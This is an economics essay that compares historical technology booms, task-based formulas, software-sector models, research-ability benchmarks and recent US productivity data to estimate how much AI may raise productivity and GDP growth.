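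Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used both methods. For the first, they looked at how much labour productivity growth rose in two earlier booms. In Europe, it rose from 1.8% a year in 1899–1913 to 3.1% in 1921–32, as electricity spread. In the United States, it rose from 1.4% a year in 1984–95 to 2.2% in 1996–2007, during the ICT boom. If AI matches either boom, it will add between 0.8 and 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth over the next decade.

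The 0.8-point figure for ICT is much better supported than the 1.3-point figure for electricity. Both measure the whole rise in productivity growth, not just the part due to the technology. The difference is small for ICT, since Crafts and Woltjer estimate that its contribution rose by 0.73 points when the boom began. It is large for electricity, whose contribution in the United States they estimate rose by only 0.27 points in the 1920s, even with spillovers. The United States led the world in electrifying its factories, so electricity probably does not explain all of a 1.3-point rise in Europe.

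Aghion and Bunel also used electricity to predict when AI would raise growth. Electricity's gains came about 30 years after the invention, and machine learning became prominent in the 1990s, so they expected AI's gains within a few years. Counting 30 years from ChatGPT's release would put the gains in 2052. Either way, they expect this boost to end once the whole economy has adopted AI.

### Adding up tasks

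The other method, which the economist Daron Acemoglu applied to AI in 2024, starts with the jobs people do. It multiplies the share of tasks that AI could help with by the share of those where using it would pay, and then by the saving on each. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, give a rough version of a forecast by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. AI could help with 30% of tasks, firms would profitably automate 20% of those, and each would cost 30% less:

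$$0.30 \times 0.20 \times 0.30 = 0.018$$

That is a gain of 1.8% over ten years, or 0.18 points a year. The OECD's full model, which also follows the effects from one industry to another, gives higher results. *Miracle or Myth*, the 2024 paper by Filippucci, Gal and Schief that presents the model, puts the gain at 0.25 to 0.6 points of TFP growth a year, or 0.4 to 0.9 points of labour productivity growth. A 2025 update, summarised in SUERF's *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies*, gives 0.4 to 1.3 points for labour productivity in countries such as the United States and Britain, which have large finance and ICT industries. The range for Italy and Japan is 0.2 to 0.8 points.

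Acemoglu forecast 0.07 percentage points of TFP growth a year, while Aghion and Bunel got 0.68 from the same formula. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists their inputs side by side. The last column of the table below starts from Acemoglu's 0.07 and replaces his inputs with Aghion and Bunel's, one after another.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Forecast after the switch (points a year) |
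|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 0.20 |
| Share of those tasks where AI is profitable | 23% | 50% | 0.43 |
| Labour cost saving on each task | 27% | 40% | 0.64 |
| Labour's share of value added, adjusted for exposure | 53.5% | 57% | 0.68 |

The estimates differ most in exposure. Acemoglu's 20% comes from a study that rated individual tasks, and Aghion and Bunel's 60% from one that rated the abilities each job requires. A study of computer vision found that AI was worth using for 23% of suitable tasks at the prices of the time. Acemoglu kept that share fixed for ten years, while Aghion and Bunel assumed that computing costs would fall 22% a year, which would make AI worth using for about half of those tasks. The cost savings differ because only Aghion and Bunel included a trial in which programmers became 56% more productive.

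Acemoglu's assumption that AI costs will stay the same is now his hardest to defend. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make AI models three times more efficient every year. But raising the share of exposed tasks that are profitable to automate from 23% to 50% would, on its own, only raise Acemoglu's forecast to 0.14 percentage points a year, so the disagreement is mostly about how many tasks are exposed to AI.

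Data on AI use provide a partial check on Acemoglu's forecast. His first two inputs imply that AI will take over or speed up 4.6% of work within ten years. Americans already use AI in 6.3% of their working hours, which suggests that the forecast is too low. However, Korinek, Jones and colleagues estimate in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026) that 14% of tasks were within AI's reach in mid-2026 and that people used it about 10% of the times they did those tasks, or for 1.4% of all work. The 6.3% figure comes from a survey that counts any hour in which someone uses AI, however little it helps, so the share of work in which AI is useful is probably between 1.4% and 6.3%.

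### AI as a method of inventing

Aghion and Bunel's forecasts leave out how AI might improve research. An advance that makes research and development more productive is called an invention in the method of inventing, and hybrid corn is the classic example. In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches described it as a method of breeding better corn for particular places, which meant breeders could use it repeatedly.

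Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2018), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, argued that deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, could be a method of invention with uses across many fields. Crafts agreed, and put ICT in the same category. Bontadini and colleagues combined the two classifications:

| | Not a general-purpose technology | General-purpose technology |
|---|---|---|
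| **Not a method of inventing** | Bessemer converter (for making steel), industrial robots | Steam power, electricity, autonomous vehicles |
| **A method of inventing** | Hybrid corn | ICT, deep learning |

By this classification, ICT is the technology most similar to AI, which gives some reason for caution about AI's effect on growth. ICT helped researchers a great deal, but its contribution to growth still more than halved after 2004.

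Whether better research raises growth permanently depends on whether new ideas get harder to find. Aghion and Bunel think AI could raise growth permanently by helping people produce ideas. In Korinek and colleagues' model, each advance makes the next one harder, so a lasting 10% increase in research input raises the stock of ideas by about 3.5% over decades, and growth then returns to its old rate. Even in their most extreme scenario, AI increases the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030. They think this is probably a lower bound, partly because they left out the possibility that research and automation would speed each other up.

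### From software to AI

Steam's small share of the economy limited its effect on growth at first, but Bontadini and colleagues argue that AI doesn't have this problem because it improves software, which is already a large industry. Producing and delivering software makes up about 4% of GDP in some economies. Steam-engine production didn't reach that share until the 1860s, about 100 years after the technology arrived. If AI also improves other knowledge work, such as design and marketing, the share of GDP it affects rises to 10% to 15%.

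They divide the economy into a sector that produces knowledge and a sector that uses it. If TFP in the knowledge sector grows faster than elsewhere by $d$ points a year, labour productivity growth rises by:

$$\omega d + \frac{s_R}{s_L} d$$

Here $\omega$ is the knowledge sector's share of output, $s_R$ is the share of income that knowledge capital earns, and $s_L$ is labour's share. The first term is the gain from producing knowledge more efficiently. The second is the gain from firms using more software and designs as these become cheaper. The estimate for the United States sets $\omega$ and $s_R$ at 0.15, $s_L$ at 0.6 and $d$ at 2.5, which gives 0.375 + 0.625 = 1 point a year. The estimate for Europe uses a smaller share, 0.10, and a $d$ of 1, which gives about 0.3 points. The model cannot show how long either economy would take to reach these gains.

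The weak point of this estimate is the figure of 2.5 percentage points. TFP in American software industries grew 2.1 points a year faster than in business as a whole in 2012–17, and 4.7 points faster in 2017–24. Bontadini and colleagues attribute the whole increase of 2.6 points to generative AI, rounding it down to 2.5. But ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so very few businesses were using generative AI for most of 2017–24. Some of the increase may also not be real, because American statisticians began adjusting cloud-computing prices for quality in data from 2016, which could make output in these industries appear to grow faster.

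The 1-point estimate also assumes that AI will improve marketing and design as much as software. If only software benefits, which is 5% of the economy, the boost is about 0.33 points a year. If AI also caused only half of software's increase, the boost is about 0.17 points. The argument about size still holds, since even these lower figures are far more than steam added in its first 70 years.

Bontadini and colleagues also say that AI is already visible in the productivity statistics. Their evidence is that software contributed 1.0 percentage point a year to American labour productivity growth in 2017–24, up from 0.4 in 2012–17. This comparison counts all software as AI, and they accept that more research is needed to link the increase to AI.

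### How good AI is at research

AI has become very good at some kinds of research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models design and interpret experiments on eight problems in AI research. The models and 24 human experts proposed experiments, and a separate AI agent wrote the code and ran them, so that programming skill wouldn't affect the comparison. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best expert on each problem, though the uncertainty range is 1.15 to 4.37. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

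Their final results improved more slowly, doubling about every 15 months relative to the experts' scores, with no sign of acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose problems with quick feedback, which much of science doesn't have.

Models do worse when they have to decide what is worth studying. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had models choose the better of two AI safety proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) had six models propose 415 experiments. AI auditors judged 194 of them sound, valuable and new, but Kanke could not show that the models' top choices were better than the ones they had written down first. *IdeaTaste* (November 2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with papers that researchers later published. The proposals matched published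 ideas at only 18% of the human rate, though this method counts a good unpublished idea as a miss.

AI's weak judgement doesn't rule out a large effect, because people can choose the problems and leave much of the rest to AI. Carollo and colleagues cite AI's recent work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as a sign that AI is already speeding up research. Physical experiments are a bigger obstacle. Aghion and Bunel point out that AI can suggest millions of new materials, but laboratories still have to test them. AI's effect on research should therefore appear first in software and AI, where experiments run on computers.

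### What the productivity data show

*Understanding AI and Productivity* (Syverson, 2026), a paper for the Economic Innovation Group, reports that American labour productivity has grown about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, up from about 1.5% in the 2010s. If the faster growth lasts a decade, GDP per person will be about 7% higher than it would have been at the 2010s rate. Productivity growth is still well below the nearly 3% a year of 1995–2004.

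AI probably didn't start the pickup, which began a few months before ChatGPT came out. Syverson notes that investment in AI was still small then, and that Americans were starting businesses and changing jobs at unusual rates as the pandemic eased. Carollo and colleagues also think the causes mostly predate generative AI. They think AI has had only a small effect on productivity so far, but expect the effect to become large and persistent.

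Acemoglu's formula gives a rough idea of how much AI could have contributed. If AI saves 27% of labour costs in the 6.3% of hours in which people use it, TFP should be about 0.9% higher than without it. Over three and a half years, that is around 0.26 points a year, or a little over a third of the pickup. If people use AI in 1.4% of hours, the figure from Korinek and colleagues, the contribution falls to 0.06 points a year. Both results assume that AI saves as much in everyday use as it did in the trials.

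Syverson also checked whether productivity growth had sped up more in the sectors that use AI most. It had, but the relationship was weak enough that it could be due to chance. Retail largely explains the weakness, because its productivity growth sped up a lot even though it uses little AI. Without retail the correlation more than doubles, but Syverson admits that leaving it out is risky.

### The productivity J-curve

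Productivity statistics can miss a new technology's early benefits. Suppose a company with 100 employees assigns five of them to redesign its work around AI. Statisticians count those five people's hours but not the new way of working they create, so measured output per hour falls by about 5%. When the redesign later raises output, the statistics still omit the investment behind it, so total factor productivity (TFP) seems to grow faster than it really does. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve because a graph of the error dips and then climbs.

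Chad Syverson, Erik Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock found that for earlier technologies, the statistics could understate productivity growth for well over a decade. Slow measured growth despite wide use of AI would therefore not prove that AI had failed. The dip in measured productivity may be shallower for AI than for electricity, because firms can get AI through software and internet connections they already have.

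People could use the J-curve to explain away any disappointing figure, but it can hide only a limited amount of growth. Hiding a gain of 1 point a year for ten years would require unmeasured investment to rise by about 1% of output every year, until it took up an extra 10% of output. By comparison, all American investment in software, research, design and other knowledge is about 18% of output in the market sector. Surveys of what firms spend on training and reorganisation could show whether unmeasured investment is rising at anything like this rate. It is probably small so far, since most firms still use AI lightly.

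Comparing firms would be a better test. Companies that reorganised around AI early should eventually pull ahead of similar companies that didn't, much as American factories with unit drive did in the 1920s. If they haven't done so after several years, the J-curve will be a weak explanation for the lack of gains.

### Why AI might fall short of computers

Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, argues that unlike a spreadsheet, which does arithmetic reliably, AI can produce convincing mistakes, so someone has to check its work. Frey calls this the "verification tax". The checker needs much of the expertise that AI was supposed to replace, and checking can take up the time that AI saved. Frey also warns that firms that hire fewer junior staff will end up with fewer people able to check AI's work.

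The evidence is mixed. An AI assistant raised productivity by about 14% in customer support, where mistakes are fairly easy to spot. In a trial using tools from early 2025, experienced programmers working on their own software were 19% slower with AI, but models can now complete much longer programming tasks. Checking also takes little effort in some fields. Programmers, for example, can test code automatically. Frey's argument is stronger for law and medicine, where mistakes are serious and harder to notice.

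Aghion and Bunel think the ICT boom faded partly because it produced a few giant companies that discouraged new competitors. They worry that these companies could hold back competition in AI from the start, because they already control much of the data and computing power it needs.

### Why AI might go far beyond steam

Steam, electricity and computers may be the wrong comparison if AI eventually replaces human labour in most kinds of work. *The impact of artificial intelligence* (Garfinkel, 2023) argues that the closest precedents would then be the Industrial Revolution as a whole and the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming.

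Korinek and colleagues, writing for the Anthropic Institute, show that growth could break all records well before that point. They modelled three scenarios for the United States but did not say how likely each is. Without AI, GDP would grow 2% a year.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | 123% |
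| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

Even in the extreme scenario, AI does only about half of today's cognitive work, and robots don't improve. GDP in 2030 is 32% higher than it would have been without AI, but TFP is only 13% higher. Much of the remaining GDP gain comes from a 56% larger capital stock, including the computers that do the automated work. If capital is harder to expand, the GDP gain falls to 21%.

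Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists and other experts for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Some economists doubted that a developed country could sustain double-digit growth, since none ever has, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's account. Others thought that shortages of energy and chips, and the years needed to build power plants and data centres, would limit growth. The experts disagreed more about how highly capable AI would affect the economy than about how quickly AI would improve.
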